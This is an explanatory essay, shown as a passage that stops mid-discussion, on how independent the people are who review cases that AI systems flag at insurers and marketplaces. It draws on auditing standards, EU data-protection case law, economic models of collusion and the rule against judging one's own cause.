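# Independence of the People Who Review Cases Escalated by an AI System

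## How a flagged AI decision reaches a person, and what makes that person independent

Many organisations let AI systems make or propose decisions about individual people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, remove a post, block a bank transfer or approve a treatment. Few let the system decide every case. When a case is uncertain, serious or disputed, the system passes it to a person, who may pass it on to someone with more authority. Either step is an escalation, and the person who receives the case and decides it or recommends a decision is the reviewer. Reviewers usually work for the deploying firm, the organisation that runs the system and gains or loses from its decisions, so they judge cases in which their employer has a stake. People disagree about how much this matters. Some would keep review inside the firm, where people know the system and can repair it. Others would send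 serious cases to outsiders. A third group thinks the employer matters less than whether the reviewer has the authority, time and information to disagree with the system.

### An invented case

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI system to settle claims for water damage. Its policies cover sudden bursts but not slow leaks. A householder claims €9,000 for a ruined floor. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's report, and puts the probability of a slow leak at 60%. The insurer has set the system to pay claims below 30%, refuse those above 80%, and flag the rest for a person.

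The insurer has therefore influenced the result before anyone has looked at the claim. If it had set the upper threshold at 55%, the system would have refused the claim outright, and no reviewer, however fair, would have seen it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues more generally that human oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing competent reviewers. The study illustrates this with a routing experiment that used one model and one task and did not examine what reviewers decided.

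A routing rule now sends the claim to a queue the insurer has chosen. The queue may belong to the claims department, which is accountable for how much the firm pays out, or to a separate complaints unit, which might not be. The insurer also chooses whether the file goes to an experienced adjuster or to a recruit with forty others to clear by evening.

The insurer controls what the front-line reviewer sees when she opens the file. It can show her the plumber's full report or only the system's summary, and it can put the 60% score at the top of the screen or hide it until she has written down her own view. In this case she gets the full report, reads that a joint gave way overnight, and decides to pay.

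Because the claim exceeds €5,000, a senior claims manager has to approve the payment. He has a target for total payouts, and he overrules her. The insurer sends a refusal and closes the case unless the householder takes it to an outside dispute body, which depends partly on whether the letter mentions one. The insurer also decides who else learns of the outcome. The reviewer may never hear that her manager reversed her decision, and the engineers who maintain the system may never hear that it misclassified a burst joint as a slow leak.

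### Conflict of interest and independence

The insurer keeps €9,000 if the answer is "slow leak", whether or not the leak was slow. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a reviewer or her employer gains from a particular answer, right or wrong. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for American medicine, gives a similar definition. It describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or promotion, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict comes from the reviewer's position and exists even if she never gives in to it, so saying she has one is not a criticism of her character.

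Professionals often reply that people should look at their decisions instead. The National Academies give several reasons why this fails. The people affected usually cannot assess the decisions, those who can may do so only after the harm is done, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The last reason applies especially to escalated cases, since a rule like the insurer's deliberately selects close calls. A clash between two duties is a different problem. A reviewer who has to weigh a user's privacy against a stranger's safety faces a hard choice even if nobody stands to gain financially.

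A reviewer is independent to the extent that the deploying firm lacks power over their pay, job, selection, information and final decision. Independence depends on the reviewer's position, which makes it easier to check than whether the reviewer is fair-minded. *The Valente Case* (Beaudoin, 2015) summarises a 1985 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada distinguished impartiality, a state of mind, from independence, a status that rests on security of tenure, financial security and the court's control of the administrative matters that affect a judge's work. In a 1986 judgment, excerpted in Alexi's *Is there an individual or collective aspect to judicial independence?*, the same court added that independence has an institutional side as well as an individual one. This also applies to firms, since a reviewer with an unbreakable contract may work in a unit whose budget the firm can cut next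 quarter.

### Five parts that an outsider can check

The most obvious part of independence is whether the reviewer's income, or her organisation's, depends on her answer. The EU's directive on consumer disputes, in its chapter *Access to and Requirements Applicable to ADR Entities and ADR Procedures* (2013), requires that the pay of people who decide disputes not depend on the outcome. (ADR is alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes out of court.) A flat fee is not always enough, because GAO's *Independence*, a chapter in the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, also counts heavy reliance on income from one audited body as a threat. In the AI industry, the financial link may be shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that many experts on advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. It leaves open how much of an auditor's revenue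 can safely come from one client.

A reviewer has job security if the firm cannot dismiss her, demote her or decline to renew her contract because of her rulings. The 2013 directive requires a term of office long enough to protect independence and forbids removal without just cause. An outside organisation can lose its contract in the same way that an employee can be dismissed. GAO lists threatening to replace an auditor over a disagreement about the findings as a risk to independence.

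A reviewer's independence depends partly on who chooses her and who chooses her cases. A firm that cannot dismiss a strict reviewer can still hire a lenient one or send awkward cases to someone else. In auditing, GAO warns of outside interference with both appointments and the choice of transactions to examine.

Independence also depends on access to information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes AI developers as an extreme case of control over that access. Because developers hold the data, logs and model access that any evaluation needs, they largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public can read and how people interpret the results.

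The last part of independence is power over the final decision, meaning whether anyone in the firm can overrule the reviewer, or rewrite or shelve her finding. The natural evidence is a log. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says firms should record each time a reviewer overrides the AI system, with reasons. To test independence, one would also want a log of each time a manager overrides the reviewer, since the householder's case would appear only there.

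### Competence, impartiality and authority

A reviewer can be independent but bad at the job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, uses separate indicators for competence and organisational independence, and neither can substitute for the other. Competence is judged by how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches without the machine's help, and organisational independence by reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest.

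Independence is also different from impartiality. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome and independence as freedom from another's control or authority. An employee may judge fairly even though her employer controls her position, and an outsider who owes an insurer nothing may be biased against insurers.

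Authority is the hardest to separate from independence because it overlaps with the fifth part of independence. Authority is what the reviewer can change, while independence depends on what the firm can do to her or to her answer. The claims manager has plenty of authority but little independence, because he has a payout target to meet. A reviewer whose rulings on single claims always stand, but who cannot change the thresholds, is secure on the final decision but has narrow authority.

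*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that for oversight to reduce risk, a person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Independence from the employer is not one of these conditions, but it can affect them. A firm that controls a reviewer's pay and promotion can influence their intentions, and one that controls what they see on screen can limit their knowledge. On this account, an employee could in principle meet all four conditions, while an outsider with no way to alter the result would lack causal power.

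European law has been uneven on reviewers' independence. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but, as *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) notes, does not specify how independent the overseers must be. Several industry professionals in that study said overseers may have incentives to put business interests first. Consumer law goes further, with a recital of *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) stating that when a dispute body uses automated means to reach an outcome, the parties should be able to ask for a review by a member of its staff, who must have expertise, independence and impartiality. The new rules apply from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

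### Self-interest, self-review and pressure

Auditors sort threats to independence by how they work, and three of their categories cover most of what can go wrong with an escalated case. Self-interest means that the reviewer gains from one answer, as she would if the insurer paid a bonus for keeping payouts down. Self-review means that she is judging her own earlier work. Perhaps she labelled the old claims from which the system learned, or perhaps the householder's complaint about her refusal comes back to her own desk. Pressure means that someone with power over her wants a particular answer. GAO files pressure under two headings, "undue influence" for interference from outside the audit organisation and "structural" for an audit unit that sits in the reporting line of the people it audits. For an employee the effect is much the same. (The chapter dates from the 2018 edition; GAO's *Government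 Auditing Standards* (2024), which supersedes it, made its main changes to quality management.)

Each threat to independence needs a different remedy. Paying reviewers a flat salary removes the bonus but doesn't prevent them from reviewing their own decisions. Giving the complaint to a colleague who had no part in the refusal is a simple way to prevent self-review, and it doesn't require an outside reviewer. However, a superior can still put pressure on that colleague for as long as he controls the colleague's job. Sending the case outside the organization removes the superior's control, but the outside reviewer may face pressure from a client instead, and a consultant who helped design the thresholds would still be reviewing her own work.

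### Three hard examples

Job titles can be a poor guide to a reviewer's independence. A doctor employed by a health insurer may have a fixed salary and a contract that forbids dismissing her over her rulings. An outside contractor may earn a fee each time he upholds the firm's decision. An employee may send findings straight to a regulator, with no manager reading them first.

| Part of independence | Salaried doctor | Contractor paid per upheld decision | Employee who reports to a regulator |
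|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Does not vary with rulings | Rises with one answer | Firm sets it |
| Job security | Protected | Firm can end the contract | Weak, unless the law protects her |
| Selection | Firm hires her and routes her cases | Firm chooses him and his cases | Firm hires her and assigns her work |
| Information | Firm controls the file | Firm controls the file | Firm controls it, unless the regulator can demand more |
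| Final decision | Depends on whether a manager can overrule | Firm can disregard him | Nobody can alter the report, but the firm still decides the case |

In-house review is done by people the deploying firm employs or directs. External review is done by people the firm neither employs nor directs, even if it pays for the review. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, work by an external body that acts for a firm and under its control counts as the firm's own, so a contractor who reviews cases on those terms is doing in-house review.

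The doctor is far more independent than he is, but less independent than her contract suggests, because the insurer can keep cases away from her and can replace her with someone more pliable when she retires. The 2013 directive covers people in a similar position, who settle consumer disputes but are paid only by the trader. If a member state allows such schemes, a body with equal numbers of representatives from consumer organisations and the trader must nominate the reviewers or include them as members. The reviewers must serve at least three years, may not work for the trader for three years afterwards, and must have a budget separate from the trader's general one. European lawmakers thus allowed the trader to fund the reviewers only if the other safeguards of their independence were stronger than usual. The doctor's tenure meets the directive's requirement, but she has none of the other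 safeguards.

A firm cannot easily silence an employee who reports to a regulator unless it finds a reason to dismiss her. But she is no more independent than her colleagues when she judges a particular case, because the firm can read her finding and still refuse the claim.

The five parts give a profile rather than a single score, and nobody has a formula for weighing one part against another. GAO asks auditors to evaluate threats to independence both individually and together, because several threats that are acceptable alone can be unacceptable in combination.

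### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, is the easiest figure for firms and appeal bodies to produce. People often read it as the share of all decisions that were wrong.

Suppose the insurer's system refuses 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 should have succeeded. Its error rate on refusals is 10%. Only 200 householders appeal, and 120 of them are right. A careful reviewer spots 100 of those 120 mistakes and correctly rejects the 80 unfounded appeals. Her reversal rate is 50%, five times the system's error rate. A second reviewer, who worries about his job, gets the same 200 appeals and reverses only the 20 most obvious mistakes. His reversal rate is 10%, which matches the system's error rate by coincidence, and the insurer could publish it as proof that the system works well. In both cases, nobody reviews the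 880 wrong refusals that were never appealed.

The gap between 50% and 10% in the careful reviewer's case is a selection effect: appealed cases are not a random sample of all cases. In this case, people with good claims appealed more often than people with bad ones. In other settings, people with spare time or lawyers might appeal more often. Mistakes in the customer's favour hardly ever appear among appeals, because nobody appeals against a payment. Selection also affects comparisons between an outside body and a firm's own staff. The outside body often sees disputes that remain unresolved after one review, so its reversal rate would differ even if both sets of reviewers judged identically.

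A better estimate of the error rate needs someone with no stake in the outcome to decide a random sample of all cases again, appealed or not, from the full file. The reversal rate becomes informative once that estimate is available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its decisions.

### Catching, reporting and correcting

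A review route, inside or outside the firm, should be judged on whether it catches a failure, reports it to someone who can act on it, and leads to its correction. In the invented case, the front-line reviewer caught the mistake, but nobody reported it and the manager undid the correction.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers and illustrates them with hospital examples. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient works in real time. A developer who notices the system drifting across many patients, and retrains it, works on the system as a whole. A compliance officer may use patients' reports to insist on the retraining. If the insurer's manager had approved the €9,000, that would have paid for the householder's floor without stopping the system from misreading plumbers in later claims.

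*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person is formally in charge but cannot in practice judge independently. The paper suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. A reversal rate captures little of this. The three questions can also have different answers for the same route. An outside dispute body may order the insurer to pay one householder but have no power over the thresholds. An engineer inside the firm may fix the system in an afternoon and tell no one, so the people whose claims it wrongly refused last year will not find out.

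## The case for keeping review inside the firm

An engineer who works for the insurer can repair its system in an afternoon because she has access to it. Supporters of in-house review base their case on advantages like this. They accept that an employee has a conflict of interest, but they think a firm can contain it with safeguards, whereas an outsider would struggle to acquire the knowledge an employee picks up at work.

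### What employees can do

The reviewer who approved the €9,000 claim may read thirty plumbers' reports a week. She may know that one repair company ticks "gradual damage" on every form, or that the engineers changed the model on Tuesday and it has produced odd scores since. An outsider sees the file and can ask only for documents he knows exist. However, someone who works with a system every day can get used to its mistakes.

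Employees can act faster than an outside body. A case about a ruined floor can wait a week, but a reviewer may have only minutes to stop a bank transfer to a fraudster. An employee on shift can stop it herself, while an outside body has to receive the file, confirm that it has authority and find someone free. An outside body could run a night desk, but the desk would need much of the access and training that employees have, including live access to the bank's systems.

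Confidentiality is an argument for internal review, but a weaker one than it first appears. A claim file may contain bank details or medical records, and an employee who needs it for her work can normally read it on the same legal basis that lets the insurer handle the claim. Giving the file to a separate organisation is a further disclosure, which needs its own justification and usually a security agreement. These requirements add delay and expense, but they rarely prevent outside review, since outside dispute bodies already read such files.

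The volume of cases is a stronger argument for internal review. Suppose a large platform's AI system decides 200,000 cases a day and flags 2% of them for review. At ten minutes each, the 4,000 flagged cases take about 667 hours, a full day's work for about 95 reviewers. A firm can recruit and train that many people or bring in contractors. A dispute body that hears a few hundred cases a month could not handle that many. But this argument applies only to the bulk of cases, and people who want outside review usually want it for the few serious ones.

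In-house reviewers can help fix the cause of a mistake as well as the individual case. If the insurer's reviewer tells the engineers that the system mistakes burst joints for slow leaks, the engineers can retrain it and search last year's refusals for the same error. An outside body that sees only one householder's file may not notice a pattern. In the invented case, nobody told the engineers. Supporters of in-house review would call this a fault in the insurer's reporting, which the insurer could fix.

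Supporters' last argument is that the insurer should make the decision because the householder can sue it and a regulator can fine it. If an outsider decided, the insurer could blame a bad result on someone who had no power to change the system. Liability also gives a firm a reason to want correct answers, but only when the people it has wronged come forward. In the earlier example, the insurer saved money on the 880 wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

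### The safeguards

Supporters of in-house review do not simply trust employees to be fair. They propose to change the reviewer's position in four ways:

- **A reporting line to the board.** The reviewer can take a disagreement past the claims manager to the directors.
- **Protection from dismissal.** The firm cannot remove her because her rulings are expensive.
- **Pay unconnected to outcomes.** Neither she nor anyone who can overrule her earns more when the firm pays out less.
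- **Separate audit.** People who took no part in the decisions check a sample of them, including cases that nobody appealed.

The pay safeguard has to cover managers who can overrule reviewers, as well as the reviewers themselves. In the invented case, the householder would still have lost if the front-line reviewer had been on a flat salary, because the manager who overruled the reviewer had a payout target. Separate audit guards against a different danger, that a reviewer with job security and a flat salary will agree with the system out of habit.

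### The Three Lines Model

Many firms already organise their internal checks around the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The model divides risk management into three roles. At the insurer, the first line would be the claims department, which runs the AI system and is responsible for its results. The second would be specialists, such as a compliance or quality team, who monitor, advise and challenge the claims department. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to both the board and management.

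Internal audit gets most of the safeguards. In the version of the model that applied until July 2026, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the head without managers present. Auditors have unrestricted access to the people and data they need. They still talk regularly to managers, because the IIA regards their knowledge of the organisation as part of their value.

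Second-line specialists are less independent than internal auditors. Some report directly to the board, as the law requires in some regulated financial institutions, but the IIA says they are "never fully independent from management" whatever their reporting lines. IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) also places the first two lines within line management and only internal audit outside it.

Internal auditors keep their independence partly by making no management decisions, so they cannot settle the householder's escalated claim. Whoever settles it is doing management's work and belongs to the first or second line. The three lines model therefore protects the auditors who check reviews afterwards more strongly than it protects the reviewer. Auditors might find that managers keep overruling well-founded payments, but a householder whose claim was not in the sample would benefit only if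 the insurer then reopened old cases.

The reporting line also has a weakness. The IIA notes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may sit on the board or even chair it. If an auditor complains to such a board about the chief executive's cost targets, the chief executive is one of the people hearing the complaint.

The IIA replaced the earlier paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Doug Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is the same and that internal audit's reporting line to the board still helps support it. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new definition of the second line is so broad that it could include the finance department and even production supervisors. If he is right, a firm could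 call almost any reviewer a second-line check without giving her any particular protection.

The new statement also calls for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line work. The earlier paper concluded that internal audit is not independent of activities it runs, so the board needs someone else to examine them. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said that sharing responsibilities between the two lines did not threaten internal audit's independence. That is weak evidence, because the respondents were judging their own independence.

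### A protected insider: the data protection officer

European law already provides for an employee with several of these safeguards. Article 37 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection officer at public authorities other than courts, and at organisations whose core activities involve either regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale or large-scale handling of sensitive data or criminal records. The officer may be an employee or work under a service contract.

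Under Article 39, the officer advises the firm on its legal duties, monitors whether it meets them, advises on risk assessments when asked, and deals with the data protection regulator. Under Article 38, the firm may not instruct her on how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. The firm must give her the resources she needs and access to personal data and processing operations, and she owes the firm confidentiality. She may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

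Suppose the insurer's officer concludes that the firm is unlawfully keeping old claim photographs to train its AI system. The claims director cannot demote her for this opinion or order her to change it, and she can take the matter straight to the chief executive. But the chief executive can reject her advice, because Article 39 gives her no veto. She therefore has less power over the outcome than a claims reviewer whose rulings are binding.

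In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far the protection from dismissal extends. LH became head of legal affairs at a German company in January 2018 and its data protection officer two weeks later. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was reorganising and would outsource legal advice and data protection. German law allowed it to dismiss a data protection officer only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to end employment without notice, and the lower courts held that a reorganisation did not qualify. The company appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR allowed such a strict national rule.

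In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that Article 38 of the GDPR protects a data protection officer's "functional independence" but does not regulate her employment as a whole. The article forbids dismissing her for reasons connected with her tasks. Member states may add stronger protection, but they may not prevent the dismissal of an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly.

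In a country without a rule like Germany's, an officer can therefore lose her job in a genuine reorganisation, and a dispute may depend on the employer's real motive. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Brussels case of this kind. The officer said the company had dismissed him because of his role, while the company cited unrelated professional shortcomings. He claimed three months' salary for the breach of his protection and another 17 weeks' salary for unreasonable dismissal. A large firm could easily afford to pay both amounts to remove an inconvenient officer.

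After *Leistritz*, the CJEU dealt with conflicts of interest in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (February 2023). FC chaired X-FAB Dresden's works council, which represents employees, and also became the company's data protection officer in 2015. In December 2017 the company removed him as data protection officer at the request of the regional data protection regulator. The court held that an officer may have other duties, but not ones that lead him to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because he has to review those independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at the organisation's structure and policies. The court added that national law must not make it impossible to remove an officer who has a conflict of interest.

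The case then returned to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023) decided that the chair of a works council cannot also be the data protection officer. DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* explains that a works council processes personal data itself and sometimes decides which data to process and how. The court left open whether an ordinary member of the council could do both jobs. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes* gives a more common business example, a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer.

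The same reasoning would stop the person who sets the insurer's thresholds from reviewing the claims they flag. It would not disqualify a reviewer merely because the insurer pays her and gains when she refuses a claim. The test in *X-FAB* targets self-review, and the GDPR expressly allows the data protection officer to be an employee. EU lawmakers therefore assumed that an employee can be independent with the right protections. Neither judgment examined whether officers assess their employers fairly.

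### Can a firm weaken its own safeguards?

The main objection is that a firm can undo the protections it gives its own reviewers. The insurer can shorten a reviewer's contract, merge her unit with the claims department or leave her post empty when she retires. It has the most reason to do so when her rulings become expensive, which is also when policyholders need her most.

Supporters reply that a firm can put the safeguards in a charter that managers cannot change without the board, that lawmakers can write them into statute, and that regulators can inspect them. A charter protects a reviewer from her managers but not from the directors, who may want lower payouts as much as the managers do. A regulator can act against the firm's wishes, although in *X-FAB* the regulator intervened to have an officer removed. Statute gives the firmest protection, but Article 38 covers data protection officers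 and not the far larger number of people who decide escalated cases.

Statutory protection can also shrink. German law has long required more firms to appoint a data protection officer than the GDPR does. On 4 December 2025 the German chancellor and the heads of the state governments agreed to abolish this national duty and rely on Article 37 alone. In the version of the law that the CJEU quoted in *X-FAB*, the just-cause rule applies only where appointment is mandatory. After abolition, officers whom only national law required would lose that rule and keep only the narrower protection of Article 38. *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025), a statement by the officers' professional association, BvD, predicts that many smaller firms will stop appointing officers, though their legal duties will stay the same. The association has an obvious interest in the matter, but its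 prediction is plausible because an officer costs money.

The reply succeeds only in part, and it changes the view it defends. The safeguards a firm cannot remove are those that a court, a legislature or a regulator enforces, so even the strongest form of in-house review relies on outsiders to protect the reviewer, though they may never see the householder's file.

### Premises that depend on evidence

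Some of the case rests on law or arithmetic. The insurer remains liable for its refusals whoever its reviewers are, and 4,000 flagged cases a day need a large staff. Other premises are claims about how people behave:

- Employees' knowledge of a system helps them catch its errors more than familiarity dulls their attention.
- Firms that learn of a fault repair it and look for the people it has already harmed.
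- A flat salary and a secure job are enough to keep the employer's interests out of a reviewer's judgement.
- Employees who see something wrong use the reporting line to the board, and the board acts.

The third premise matters most, because if experts favour the side that hired them even when their fee is fixed, then protecting a reviewer's pay and job will not make her neutral. Research on internal hotlines and the record of bank compliance officers, who must by law report suspicious customers to the state, are relevant to the fourth premise.

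## The case for sending serious cases outside the firm

Supporters of outside review argue that a firm's incentives will lead even honest and skilled in-house reviewers to drop some cases on which the public would want someone to act. When a firm ignores a real danger, much of the harm falls on other people, while publicity about a failure adds to the firm's own losses. The firm also controls its reviewers' careers. Most supporters would leave ordinary cases with employees and send out only those that could involve grave harm.

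### A worked example

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI system to spot dangerous products, and it flags a space heater that may catch fire. Acting on the flag means withdrawing the heater, testing it and warning buyers, which costs €5,000. If the flag is right and nobody acts, fires will do €1,000,000 of harm. If the flag has probability *p* of being right, acting on it prevents *p* × €1,000,000 of harm on average. That exceeds the €5,000 cost whenever *p* is above 0.5%, so the public would want the marketplace to act above that level.

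The marketplace's own threshold for acting is higher. If it expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, a missed fire costs it €200,000. Warning buyers also reveals that it sold a dangerous heater, and it expects to lose €15,000 in business as a result, which brings its cost of acting to €20,000. Acting is therefore worthwhile for the marketplace only when *p* × €200,000 is more than €20,000, so *p* must be above 10%. Bearing only a fifth of the harm multiplies the threshold by five, and the cost of disclosure multiplies it by four.

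If 1,000 heaters are flagged and each flag has a 4% chance of being right, about 40 of the heaters are dangerous. Acting on every flag would cost €5 million and prevent €40 million of harm. But the marketplace would spend €20 million to avoid €8 million of its own losses, so it drops all 1,000 flags. This can happen without anyone lying or ignoring evidence. An analyst adds up the firm's costs, a manager sets the threshold at 10%, and a reviewer reads each file fairly and closes it because 4% is below the threshold.

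The example assumes that the marketplace loses the €15,000 but society does not, because buyers go to another shop instead. If society lost the money too, the public's threshold would be 2% and the gap would be smaller.

Different penalties move the marketplace's threshold as follows:

| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of missing a real danger | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
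| Firm bears a fifth of the harm | €20,000 | €200,000 | 10% |
| Firm bears all the harm | €20,000 | €1,000,000 | 2% |
| Firm bears all the harm and disclosure is free | €5,000 | €1,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Firm bears a fifth and pays a €3.8 million fine | €20,000 | €4,000,000 | 0.5% |
| Firm bears a fifth and pays a €10 million fine | €20,000 | €10,200,000 | About 0.2% |

Full liability removes most of the gap, but not all, because the marketplace still loses business when it warns people. A fine for missed dangers can remove the rest, but without a penalty for false alarms, it can also lead the marketplace to act on too many flags. Under the €10 million fine, the marketplace would act on 1,000 flags that each have a 0.3% chance of being right, at a cost of €5 million, to prevent €3 million of harm. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, found the same effect in a model of banks, where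 excessive fines make reports of suspicious customers less informative.

### How much of the harm does the firm bear?

How much of the harm a firm bears depends partly on who gets hurt. A lender that overlooks a fraudulent loan application loses its own money, so it has good reason to catch the fraud. A firm bears less of the harm when the victims are strangers to it or cannot trace their loss to it. The firm's share also depends on the law, which is unsettled for AI. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill by a Democrat in the US House of Representatives that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

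Internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show that it weighed costs of this kind. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the 2025 articles that revealed them. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

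Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture, that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that it did not wait for regulators to force it to act. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

The 95% threshold proves little by itself, because a mistaken ban can ruin an honest advertiser and the public would also want Meta to be fairly certain before banning one. The revenue limit is better evidence because, if it worked as the documents describe, it restricted enforcement according to what Meta would lose, regardless of the victims' losses. But this is one company, and the decisions concerned policy and budgets more than individual reviewers.

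### Does a known failure cost more?

Meta also seems to have thought that visible scam ads would cost it money. In 2025 it feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, which would probably reduce fraud but also cost it revenue. It responded with a burst of enforcement and worked to make scam ads "not findable", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

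Disclosure can also save a firm money. A marketplace may keep buyers' trust by warning them early, and may lose far more if it hides a warning that a journalist later finds. The premise therefore holds only when the firm expects to lose more by disclosing than by risking exposure later. That is most likely when the harm is hard to trace, as when a claimant never learns that an AI system misread his plumber's report.

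### Tirole's model of collusion

The firm's threshold matters only if reviewers apply it, and a reviewer might privately prefer the public's. The economist Jean Tirole, in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), modelled why someone in her position might keep quiet. The model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor, and works like this:

1. The worker's output depends on his effort and on how favourable conditions are. He knows the conditions, but the owner sees only the output.
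2. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of what the conditions are and sometimes finds nothing. She can hide proof but cannot forge it.
3. When conditions are good and the owner does not know it, the worker can take things easy and blame bad conditions for the result.
4. If the supervisor has proof that conditions are good, the worker gains from her silence and can offer her a share of the gain. The owner cannot tell whether she hid something or found nothing.
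5. The owner can prevent the deal by rewarding her for proof at least as well as the worker would reward her for silence. He can also change the worker's contract so that deception gains him less. Both remedies cost the owner something, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to him than one who never would.

In the marketplace, the public corresponds to the owner in Tirole's model, the firm to the worker, and the reviewer to the supervisor. Dropping a flag with a 4% chance of being right saves the firm €12,000, which is the €20,000 cost of acting minus its €8,000 share of the expected harm. The firm could spend up to that much to keep the reviewer quiet, so someone would have to offer her at least as much to report the case. She is in a worse position than Tirole's supervisor, because the firm she would report already pays her salary and the public normally pays her nothing. No one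 even has to propose a deal, because she can learn what the firm rewards by noticing which of her colleagues get promoted.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, applied similar reasoning to auditors. Their model assumes that internal auditors are free but may collude with a manager, and that a firm can pay for external auditors who never do. They found that punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe he may offer an auditor. Heavier liability gives a firm a stronger reason to act on a flag, but it could backfire by making a reviewer's silence more valuable if she alone has the evidence. The model isn't evidence that external auditors are incorruptible, because it assumes this from the start.

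Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that collusion adds no cost when the supervisor monitors effort and reports hard information. A log showing that the marketplace skipped a required fire test is close to hard information, but a reviewer's opinion that a heater looks dangerous in a photograph is not, and nobody could prove that she had withheld it. Employers therefore have the most influence over cases that depend on judgement, as escalated cases often do. The models describe an incentive and cannot show how many reviewers give in to it. Experiments with paid experts offer more direct evidence on that question.

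### No one may judge their own cause

Lawyers reached a similar conclusion long before economists. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces the rule that no one may judge their own cause to the Roman emperor Justinian's code. The leading English precedent is *Bonham's Case* of 1610, in which the court held that a college of physicians could not be both judge and party when it punished unlicensed doctors. In 1651, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule: people presumably act for their own benefit, and even if one party would judge well, fairness would entitle the other party to judge too. The second reason applies to a firm that reviews its own cases even if it decides them all correctly.

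The US Supreme Court extended the rule to people with no personal stake in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972). The mayor of the village of Monroeville, Ohio, had fined a driver $50 on each of two traffic charges. He kept none of the money, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's income from 1964 to 1968. The Court held that this position could tempt an average person to favour conviction, and that the chance of a new trial elsewhere did not fix the problem. Two justices dissented because they saw no reason to assume that mayors would break their oaths often enough to justify a blanket rule.

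The majority distinguished an earlier case about the mayor of Xenia, who had little executive power and too remote a link to the city's finances to suggest bias. The insurance manager with a payout target resembles the mayor of Monroeville, while a salaried reviewer in a separate complaints unit is closer to the mayor of Xenia. This supports the view that a firm can limit the conflict of interest by changing the reviewer's position.

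These rulings concern courts, and the law has been more lenient with private firms, as in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), which FindLaw reproduces. MetLife both decided and paid disability claims under an employer's benefit plan. It encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart disorder, to apply for government disability benefits, which required her to show that she could not work. MetLife received three-quarters of her backdated payment. It then refused to extend its own benefits, finding that she could do a desk job. It had not given its own experts all her doctors' reports.

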